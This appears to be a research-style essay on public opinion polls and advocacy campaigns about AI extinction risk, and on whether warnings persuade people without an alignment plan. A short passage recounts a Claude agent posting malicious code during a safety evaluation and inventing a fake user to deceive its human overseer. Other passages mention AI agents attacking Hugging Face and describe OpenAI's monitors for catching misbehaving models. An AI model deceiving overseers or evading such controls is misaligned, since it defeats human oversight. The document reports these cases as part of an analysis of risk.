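National polls avoid the problem of an audience that chose to attend, but their results depend heavily on wording. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between May 29 and June 3, 2026, thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a figure more than twice as high, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

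Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but the questions also differ. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would not call it likely but could still be very concerned. The higher figures are probably the better guide to whether people take the warning seriously, since most researchers who give it don't claim that extinction is certain.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Concern among liberals grew while nobody had an alignment plan, so people can evidently come to believe the warning without one.

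The reason conservatives didn't move is less clear. They may have begun to associate the danger with regulation, as solution aversion predicts, or they may be following Donald Trump, who opposes slowing AI down because he is worried about China. Either way, the chance to warn people before the parties take sides may be disappearing, but it isn't gone yet. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which few people thought either party had an advantage on AI.

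Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. Voters who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely to name it than voters overall. They made up 27% of all voters, and 25% of all voters both held that view and left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% of all voters, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, though this estimate is rough because the poll's figures are rounded.

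The headline's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter might rank AI third. But the gap between what these voters believed and what they prioritized is very large. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it. Voters may instead think nobody can do anything about extinction, and so save their attention for prices and health care. The poll doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the lack of a plan would explain the gap only if the second is right.

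Low everyday worry would look the same in both cases. In early 2025, the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and found that 56% worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects on their lives and society.

Research on AI and jobs suggests that the absence of a plan can make people more concerned. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in early 2026, though AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. In a March survey of 6,594 people, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year.

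This counts against the prediction that people will see a problem without a plan as hopeless and stop thinking about it. The comparison with alignment is imperfect, because people know that governments can write employment policies. Voters may be angry about a missing policy because they see it as negligence, but regard a missing scientific discovery as bad luck. Advocates could encourage similar anger about alignment by pointing out that companies are choosing to build superintelligence before anyone has made the discovery.

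Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2026, after a warning about AI by Jacob Coxon went viral, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported it. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Within about two days, Ted Cruz, who had previously objected to AI regulation, called the risk "scary as hell". Hubinger's admission that there was no plan did not keep politicians from responding, and it may well have been part of what scared them.

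The Argument's poll came before both this episode and the attack on Hugging Face, so its figure for priority may be out of date. Repeating the question now would be informative, because people have since had two large reasons to worry, and there is still no alignment plan.

### The reasons people give for disagreeing

If people dismiss the warning because there is no solution, some of them should say so when asked. In 2023, researchers asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

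| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The lack of a solution does not appear on the list. The closest remark came from one respondent, who complained about "doom and gloom" and added, "It is inevitable whatever AI becomes."

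The people who expected humans to keep control had almost the opposite objection, that the solution was obvious. One wrote that AI "will only do as programed", and another could not see why someone wouldn't just shut off the computer. They aren't worried because they assume that something like an alignment plan already exists, and learning that it doesn't might change their minds.

The answers of the 36% who named other problems are harder to interpret. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which makes it easy to reply that nuclear war is worse. Rethink Priorities points out that someone could reject the comparison and still want governments to reduce the risk from AI. Many of the people who said that AI was not yet a threat seemed to think society could wait until AI became dangerous and then deal with it. A warning for them would have to explain why preparation takes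 so long, and a large part of the reason is that the alignment problem is unsolved.

The list doesn't prove that a plan is unnecessary, because people often don't know why they believe what they do. If Witte's model or the just-world explanation is right, some respondents who wrote that AI would not cause extinction could have been reacting to a lack of hope without realizing it. The survey can't separate them from people who just found the argument weak.

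The other reason is that Rethink Priorities analyzed only the people who disagreed. The 2023 commenter was mostly concerned about people who accept the danger and then do nothing, who would have agreed with the statement. A pollster could learn more by finding voters who think extinction is likely but don't rank AI highly, and asking them why. The commenter's view would be supported if they said "I don't think anyone can stop it", but not if they said "it won't happen for decades".

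### Support for measures nobody yet knows how to meet

The strongest polling evidence against the commenter comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. In it, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they control it, and 8% disagreed. Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical answers. Most respondents therefore agreed that companies should wait for an alignment plan, without being promised one.

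However, many people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and this one didn't mention a downside. It also left out the fact that nobody knows how to control such an AI, and gave no indication of how long the wait might be. A voter who thinks OpenAI could demonstrate control by next spring is agreeing to a short delay. It would be much stronger evidence against the commenter's claim if 82% still agreed after reading that the wait might last for decades.

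The institute made some of its questions harder by forcing voters to choose between two policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe also beat no regulation, by 63% to 17%. But voters preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

The same thing happened with data centers. An identically worded ban on local data centers had 57% support when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative included safety rules and protections for workers. A ban can therefore look popular in a poll that offers no milder option, and advocates who rely on such a poll may be surprised when a politician proposes standards instead.

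The standards in the survey are attractive partly because they would require guardrails that stop AI from evading human control. Nobody knows how to build guardrails that would reliably contain a superintelligence, so voters were comparing a ban that governments could enforce with standards that companies might be unable to meet. Voters who learned this might come to prefer the ban. Believing that a technical solution is available could therefore be a bigger obstacle to public support for a ban than knowing there is none.

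Other polls also show support for restrictions and a similar preference for stopping short of a ban. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% support for independent safety standards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. When asked specifically about superintelligence, more than half of voters opposed letting companies build it, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

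A prohibition would eventually need other countries to join, and public support for that is weaker. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% wanted the United States to coordinate with its allies on standards and 26% were opposed. An agreement with China would be a bigger step than coordinating with allies.

None of these polls measured what people did. Agreeing with a statement takes a few seconds and carries no risk, while a politician who regulates AI companies will make wealthy enemies. The AI Policy Institute, which works on AI policy, also chose the questions, and it is hard to imagine many voters opposing a "guaranteed off switch", which 86% supported. The polls do show that the public is willing to endorse restrictions despite the lack of technical solutions, but not that it would punish a politician who ignored them.

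### An experiment that would vary the remedy

Blue Rose Research's work on campaign videos may be the closest anyone has come to testing the effect of offering a remedy for an AI danger. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the firm tested more than a thousand videos to see how much they increased support for Democrats, and populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. The sample script includes a prediction that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and an "American Stability Plan" that would guarantee people a new job, health care and housing. But because the comparison was with videos on other topics, the results can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the warning.

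Nobody seems to have given large groups the same warning about superintelligence with different remedies at the end. Earlier researchers varied other things. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, for example, describes tests of news articles and videos on Americans and Dutch people. An experiment that varied the remedy would be fairly simple. Everyone would read the same account of the danger, followed by one of five randomly assigned endings.

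| Version | What people read after the warning | What it would suggest if this version did better than the warning alone |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | A neutral passage of the same length about the history of computers | (the version for comparison) |
| Demand | Governments should prohibit superintelligence | People need something to ask for |
| Policy plan | The same prohibition, with details of a treaty, inspections of chip factories and data centers, and penalties | People need to see how it could work |
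| Technical plan | A method for keeping superintelligence under control | People need a solution to the underlying problem |
| Positive vision | Life in a country with excellent specialized AI and no superintelligence | People need a future to look forward to |

A technical plan is hard to test as a message because none exists. Researchers could ask readers to suppose that scientists had found a method, but people may react differently to an imaginary solution than to a real one. Or they could describe current alignment research and admit that it may fail. This would measure what an advocate could achieve today, but if it had no effect, a defender of the plan-first view could reply that readers had noticed the plan was unfinished. Running both versions would be worthwhile if there was enough money.

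The experiment should measure belief, priority and action separately. Researchers could measure belief with the Harvard question about the chance of extinction if companies proceed unimpeded, and priority by asking people to choose their two most important issues from a list. To measure action, they could offer everyone the same chance to write to their representative and to donate part of their payment, and then deliver the letters and the money. An effective technical plan might raise one measure and lower another, since people who think scientists have solved the problem have less reason to be afraid or to support a prohibition.

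Researchers should also ask whether readers think anything can prevent the danger, and whether they think scientists already know how to control superintelligence. The first question would help researchers tell whether a plan failed to persuade because remedies don't matter or because readers didn't believe in this one. The second would show how people respond when they know no alignment plan exists. A sixth group that read nothing about AI would show whether the warning alone had any effect.

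The main difficulty is size. The ten most-cited climate messages moved attitudes by 4 percentage points at most, so an experiment on AI should be able to detect a difference of about 3 points. Suppose that half of the people who read the warning alone support a prohibition, and that 53% do so after reading one of the other endings. The number of people needed for each version is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47] ÷ 0.03²**

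The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there were no difference, researchers would wrongly report one one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so they would detect a real 3-point difference four times out of five. The terms in square brackets measure how much the answers vary from person to person within the two groups. The first part comes to 7.84, the brackets to 0.4991 and the last part to 0.0009, so n is about 4,350.

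Five versions would therefore need about 21,750 people. If Trippenbach and colleagues had divided their 1,063 respondents among the five versions, they could have reliably detected only differences of about 13 points or more, far more than a few paragraphs are likely to produce.

Comparing four endings with the warning alone also raises the odds of at least one false positive. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by four, which raises the requirement to about 6,200 people per version, or 31,000 in total. Goldwert and colleagues' experiment on climate activism was almost exactly that size. Effects on rare actions take even more people to detect. If 5% of people would write a letter after the warning alone, detecting a rise to 6% would take about 8,150 people per version even without the correction.

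A survey of 31,000 people would not be very expensive. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 online participants, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, the survey would cost a little under $50,000, though a longer one with real donations would cost more.

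## Campaigns that warned without offering a solution

Nobody has run that experiment, but campaigners have been trying different messages on the public since 2023, all without an alignment plan to offer. Some only gave a warning. Others asked for time to find a solution, a halt to the most advanced AI, or proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence.

### Warning alone

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not include a policy, demand or technical proposal.

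The Center for AI Safety deliberately left solutions out of its statement on extinction risk. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks told the New York Times the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about specifics could all sign it. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". Much of the warning's force came from its signatories, and a detailed policy would probably have driven some of them away. The three company heads had not signed a letter two months earlier that asked their companies to pause.

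Hendrycks did suggest some remedies in the press release. He called for guardrails, new institutions and "global action", and compared the task to international cooperation to prevent nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reports that the organization soon backed several proposals from AI ethics researchers, such as making developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. These suggestions were vague or aimed mainly at other dangers, and most people who heard about the statement probably never came across them.

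Politicians responded within days. The newsletter reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". It also says that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months before, but a new federal research plan now called for work on existential risk. The statement can't have caused that change, because the White House had published the plan a week earlier.

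In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the warning in her annual State of the Union speech. ANSA (2023) reports that she proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, similar to the United Nations panel on climate change. This fits Kingdon's account, since the signatories had given her a problem and she attached a solution that governments already knew how to set up. But a panel that studies AI is a modest response to a warning about extinction. When campaigners don't name a remedy, they leave the choice to politicians, who will usually pick something easy.

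Some critics also noticed the missing demand. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) pointed out that AI isn't a natural disaster like a tsunami, and that if it was causing existential worry, "maybe it's time to put the brakes on". Goudarzi also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from practices like data theft and heavy energy use. Both doubted the sincerity of people who called their own product a threat to humanity and kept building it. Neither objected that scientists had no way to align superintelligence.

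Paul Christiano faced the same objection in November 2026. He developed the technique of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In September he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation while saying publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He then gave three public lectures in Toronto, hosted by Hinton.

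*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) recounts that on the first evening, Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast as they could. He told the audience that for most of them, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Hinton admitted that for most of his career he had assumed it would be good if neural networks became smarter than people. He now thinks nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control.

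*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the danger but offers no remedy. It covers the weaknesses of training on people's ratings and retells Christiano's story of a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, then created a fake user to persuade the human in charge that the code was acceptable.

The lectures did offer a solution. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that developers should "slow down immediately until we actually have the infrastructure to slow down later". He explained that this meant "not training GPT-7" rather than abandoning AI. The program in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* shows that the whole third evening was about shared safety standards and international cooperation. Some people therefore read about both the warning and the demand, while others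 read only the warning, depending on which article they saw. Campaigners who want people to hear their solution may need to make it as easy to quote as the warning.

A few days later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano made a more specific request. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months. He worries that if the companies later slow down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and get ahead. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves.

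The technology news site Futurism was hostile. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, Wilkins (2026) called the appearance "bizarre" and asked why researchers who believed this weren't spending every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. The article also applied the coin flip to "the next year or so", although Christiano had been talking about three years at the fastest possible pace. Soares had argued that listeners become suspicious when a request doesn't fit the warning, and Wilkins's reaction suggests that they also compare the warning with the speaker's job. An alignment plan would not have satisfied Wilkins, but a good explanation of why Christiano thinks he can reduce the danger as a board member might have.

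### Asking for time

The company heads didn't sign the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the institute dates to March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI companies to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

The signatories also wanted companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors to check that everyone followed them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system meeting them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up new regulators, track large amounts of computing power, make companies liable for harm and pay for technical safety research. The letter also included a positive vision of a long "AI summer", in which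 people would enjoy the systems they already had and society would get a chance to adapt. Three weeks later, the institute published its policy recommendations in a separate paper.

Of the four kinds of plan, only the alignment plan was missing, and the signatories expected experts to produce something like it while the companies waited. The delay therefore had a purpose, which answers the 2023 commenter who saw no point in delaying death by a year or two. But six months was very optimistic, and the plan depended mostly on the words "at least," which allowed for a longer pause. More than three years later, nobody has a way to make superintelligence safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

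The letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, when Fortune (2023) covered it on March 29. The total eventually reached 31,810. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged in its FAQ that some signatories disagreed with parts of the letter and that someone had maliciously added false names before the launch. None of the leading companies paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July.

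Before pausing, the companies needed an assurance that their rivals would stop too, because a company that paused would have lost ground to any that didn't. A policy plan can provide that assurance. Including a promising research program in the letter would not have changed the companies' situation, so the lack of an alignment plan does not explain why the letter failed.

Team Human, a 2026 campaign led by YouTube creators, asks people to sign *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. Signers agree that AI is moving faster than our ability to control it and call for a global slowdown through international agreements. "The Plan", a section of the campaign's site, begins with a demand to slow down AI. Under this plan, governments would track and guard the specialized chips that advanced AI runs on, as they do with the ingredients for nuclear weapons. The United States, China and other major countries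 would agree to slow down together, and a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they complied.

This is a demand with the outline of a policy plan. The creators address the missing alignment plan in one sentence, writing that a slowdown gives humanity time to figure out how to stay in control. They don't explain on the site how anyone will figure that out. However, the campaign works hard to persuade people that the demand could succeed. It tells them that countries have already limited nuclear weapons, saved the ozone layer and eradicated smallpox, and that "Your voice can compel governments to act". It asks for a postal code to send each signature to the signer's own representative. Witte would count nearly all of this persuasion as efficacy, and it resembles the most successful message in Goldwert and colleagues' climate experiment.

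In 2023, the Center for AI Safety issued a warning that asked for nothing specific. It later promised to deliver Team Human's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. It may have decided that people had already heard the warning and that a demand was now more useful.

Team Human's creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, though many people subscribe to more than one channel. Mark Rober has 83.1 million, and the science channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million. These figures indicate how many people the campaign might reach, but not how many have signed or changed their minds.

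Even a signature would be hard to interpret, because the site lists many reasons for concern besides extinction, such as deepfakes, scams and children who grow up with algorithms their parents never chose. One creator signed because of the attack on Hugging Face, another to protect the environment, and another to fight misinformation. Appealing to many concerns is a sensible way to build a coalition, but a legislator who receives a thousand signatures won't know how many signers believe AI could cause extinction.

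The campaign also had unusual help. Team Human told visitors that the heads of all four leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown and that more than 1,300 of their employees had asked governments to make one possible. One of those heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. If governments negotiate a slowdown, it will be very difficult to say how much the YouTubers contributed.

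### Asking for a stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought a six-month pause was far too little. In a March 2023 TIME article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data center. He wrote that nobody had a plan for surviving superhuman AI, and that he expected everyone on Earth to die if someone built it under present conditions.

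John Sherman had worked in television and video production for decades and knew nothing about AI when he came across this article, according to Transformer. He now runs a nonprofit that tries to explain the risk of extinction to ordinary people. His case shows that reading that the problem has no solution can lead someone to a new career rather than to despair. But one case is weak evidence of how other readers responded, especially since those who gave up hope are unlikely to be interviewed about the article.

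The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced from a podcast. In them, he suggested that people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs and setting fire to them. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down the companies' work. Campaigners who ask for something as drastic as a worldwide halt must say very clearly who should carry it out and how.

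In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI made the halt its official objective. It wants the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, worldwide. It expects normal political bargaining to weaken most bills into ineffective compromises, and thinks policymakers will pass strong enough laws if and only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their children. The 2023 commenter thought people could believe the warning and still do nothing, while MIRI expects them to act once they believe it strongly enough. The members of Congress who praised Soares's book in private but wouldn't do so in public are a problem for MIRI's view, although it could reply that they haven't fully understood yet.

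MIRI wants the halt to last until humanity knows how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and says that never building it would be a tragedy. In the meantime, it makes a smaller request, which is for governments to build an "off-switch". They would set up international controls on computing power and a quick procedure for using them, so that they could halt dangerous AI development if they ever decided to. This request may persuade more people, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can still see the value of being able to stop.

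The critical comments under MIRI's strategy are mostly about whether the danger is real. One commenter put the chance of extinction this century below 20%, thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% if there is no global pause, and complained that MIRI's arguments didn't yield predictions anyone could test in advance. Another worried less about MIRI's particular scenario than about humanity developing AI at breakneck speed without "anything resembling a GOOD vision of the future with this tech". This commenter expected that vision from AI's developers, though people usually expect it from whoever wants to stop a technology, and found "it'll be fine" unconvincing.

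In 2024, MIRI was considering a short book for general readers, among other projects, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title offers little hope, but it implies a demand that nobody build superintelligence. The book became a bestseller, and Soares went on tour. In February 2026, he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Transformer suggests that Sanders was receptive because he has spent his career fighting unaccountable billionaires. If so, the book reached someone who already had a remedy in mind, which is to take power away from the people who run large companies.

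MIRI explained less in its next campaign. In November 2026 it launched advertisements with the slogan "do not accept", and it planned to show a video in cinemas and put up outdoor advertising in New York. MIRI's chief executive said that the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence and that the campaign would let people see what companies were signing them up for, "and say no".

In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) thought the video was unlikely to convince anyone new to the subject, and complained that it never defined superintelligence or explained why superintelligence would threaten everything people love. An emotional appeal normally makes people feel bad about something and then tells them how to stop it. According to rcc, the video makes people feel bad about extinction and then asks them to stop superintelligence without connecting the two, so the emotion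 only convinces viewers that human extinction would be bad, which they already thought. rcc compared it to an imagined advertisement that accused scientists of trying to kill you and directed you to a website for the details.

Two people disagreed. One said that plenty of viewers already distrust AI companies and know from *The Terminator* that AI might turn on humanity, so the explanation can come later. The other thought any advertising was better than none, because people who never see an advertisement about a problem may assume hardly anyone cares about it. rcc answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad customer service chatbots, which makes the connection to *The Terminator* far-fetched.

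If rcc is right, an alignment plan wouldn't improve the video, because the missing step is an explanation of why superintelligence would be hard to control. A viewer who doesn't see why superintelligence would kill anyone has no reason to fear it or to think that stopping it would save anyone. Campaigners who ask for a stop can therefore make that remedy believable mostly by explaining the danger. The advertisements might still work without that explanation, because the message that companies never asked permission appeals to people's sense of fairness and can make someone angry before they understand any of the technical argument.

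### Making safety the builder's burden

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for much more than a six-month pause. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing so. The Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the total has since reached 134,015.

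This would legally require the companies to give the public a plan, so campaigners who support it don't have to apologize for the lack of an alignment plan.

The statement doesn't specify how large a majority of scientists makes a consensus, who would measure it, or how governments would stop a company that went ahead in secret. Both a researcher who expects to solve alignment in five years and someone who thinks nobody ever will can sign it. That vagueness probably helps to attract signatures, as it did for the one-sentence statement in 2023, but the signatories might start to disagree with one another as soon as somebody announced a promising method. The second condition covers more than safety, because even if scientists all agreed that a method worked, the public could refuse superintelligence to avoid losing its jobs or its say in the future.

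*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) combines a similar prohibition with a positive vision, which the Future of Life Institute summarizes as "a better path" on which trustworthy AI amplifies human potential, protects liberty and strengthens communities. An unusual mix of organizations endorsed the declaration, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI.

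Few of these organizations have expertise in alignment, and they evidently didn't need to see an alignment plan before they joined. This is some of the better evidence that a broad coalition can form without one. It is less clear that they joined because of the danger from superintelligence. An actors' union has obvious reasons to worry about AI besides extinction, and a declaration with many parts lets each organization support the part it cares about. The unions' motives would be clearer if Congress offered them strong job protections in exchange for dropping their support for the prohibition.

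### A march and a petition

Joining a protest takes more effort than signing a petition or declaration, and protests about superintelligence have stayed small. In February 2026, about 300 people came to a PauseAI march in London, the largest the group had ever held. A month later, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for Stop the AI Race. Transformer estimates that the protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men, with signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER".

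People who think campaigners should talk less about extinction sometimes compare the London march, the biggest held by an international movement, with a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town. More than 1,800 people there signed the petition, six times as many as marched in London, and the project was dropped.

This comparison is weak evidence, however, because signing a petition takes a minute, while going to a march can take a day and require a train ticket. Comparing only petitions reverses the result, since the superintelligence statement has more than 70 times as many signatures as the Pennsylvania petition. That comparison isn't fair either, because the statement was open to the whole world. A fair comparison would divide each campaign's signatures by the number of people who heard about it, which nobody knows.

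The petition was also unusually successful. More than 800 community groups in the United States were organizing against data centers at the time, and many of them must have attracted less support. Critics have compared one of the best results from a large movement with the best result from a tiny one. PauseAI is a young organization with little money, and it might have drawn a small crowd whatever it was protesting.

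Even if the difference in enthusiasm is real, it has several possible causes. The residents in Pennsylvania were worried about something nearby and soon. They also had a demand that a local authority could grant, and a good chance of winning. The marchers in London wanted governments around the world to restrain some of the richest companies in history. So the comparison fits the view that extinction is a poor theme, but equally the view that people turn out when they think they can win. Sherman takes the second view and told Transformer that the task is "persuading people that they can make a difference". Neither explanation has much to do with alignment, because the residents only needed someone to refuse permission, not a technical solution.

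### Why the campaigns can't settle the question

None of these campaigns had an alignment plan, so there is no campaign with a plan to compare them with. Their record can still rule out the most extreme claim, that warnings about AI risk cannot persuade anyone until an alignment plan exists. Without a plan, campaigners got a prime minister to respond, assembled a coalition of unions and religious groups, and collected 134,015 signatures for a prohibition. They might have done far better with a convincing technical solution, or a solution might have made people relax and stop signing.

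The campaigns do differ in their demands and policy plans, but they differ in many other ways as well.

| Campaign | Who gave the message | Remedy | What else may have affected the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers and technology executives | A six-month pause, safety protocols and new regulators | OpenAI had just released GPT-4 |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | AI scientists and the heads of AI companies | None | The pause letter had already put AI risk in the news |
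| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Public figures and members of the public | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | MIRI's book had come out the month before |
| Team Human, 2026 | YouTube creators | A slowdown by international agreement, chip tracking and a watchdog | AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and company heads were calling for a slowdown |
| "Do not accept" advertisements, November 2026 | MIRI | Refuse superintelligence | Christiano gave his Toronto lectures in the same week |

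The pause letter and the one-sentence statement come closest to a natural experiment, because they appeared two months apart and only the letter offered a remedy. But the Future of Life Institute welcomed tens of thousands of signatures from anybody, while the Center for AI Safety wanted a few hundred impressive ones and confirmed each by email or personal contact, so the letter's larger total doesn't show that the remedy made it more persuasive. Sunak's response doesn't show that politicians prefer a warning without a remedy either, because he may have been impressed that the heads of the leading companies had signed. Many people who read the statement in May had also heard about the proposed pause in March, so they could supply the missing remedy from memory, just as smokers who watch a frightening video already know that they should quit.

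The Future of Life Institute's first petition asked for a six-month pause, and its second asked for an indefinite prohibition and drew more than four times as many signatures. This is only weak evidence against the view that large demands frighten people away, because in 2023 most people had barely used a chatbot, and by late 2025 hundreds of millions were using one every week. Many would have been readier to sign a petition about AI, whatever it proposed.

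A more basic flaw of signature counts is that they leave out everyone who read the message, felt hopeless and closed the page. If the 2023 commenter is right, a good measure needs to include these readers, because a campaign could collect 100,000 signatures while losing a million of them. Organizers also can't tell how many signatories the campaign convinced and how many were already worried.

Campaigners could learn more at little extra cost. MIRI, for example, could make a second version of its cinema advertisement that spends twenty seconds on why superintelligence would be hard to control, and a third that explains how a treaty could stop it. It could then assign the versions to cities at random and see which one leads the most people to contact their representatives. Audiences in every city would see the same news that week, so the news couldn't explain a difference between the versions.

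## Detailed plans and how they were received

The AI companies don't have an alignment plan either, so campaigners couldn't have adopted one from them. OpenAI came closest to promising one. In July 2023, it announced a "superalignment" team, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and set a goal of working out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team hoped to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

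### What the companies have published

OpenAI's current approach focuses more on catching and containing badly behaved models than on making models trustworthy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, describes three safeguards: monitoring, alignment and security. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

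The alignment part of OpenAI's plan is to improve automated scoring, so that training discourages unsafe behavior more reliably, and to train models to be more honest about what they have done. Both would improve the existing kind of training, which leaves developers unsure whether a model has good aims or only appears to. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, which will help only if the defending models are trustworthy.

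OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers a model's training, internal use and public release. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't think it has met the standard yet.

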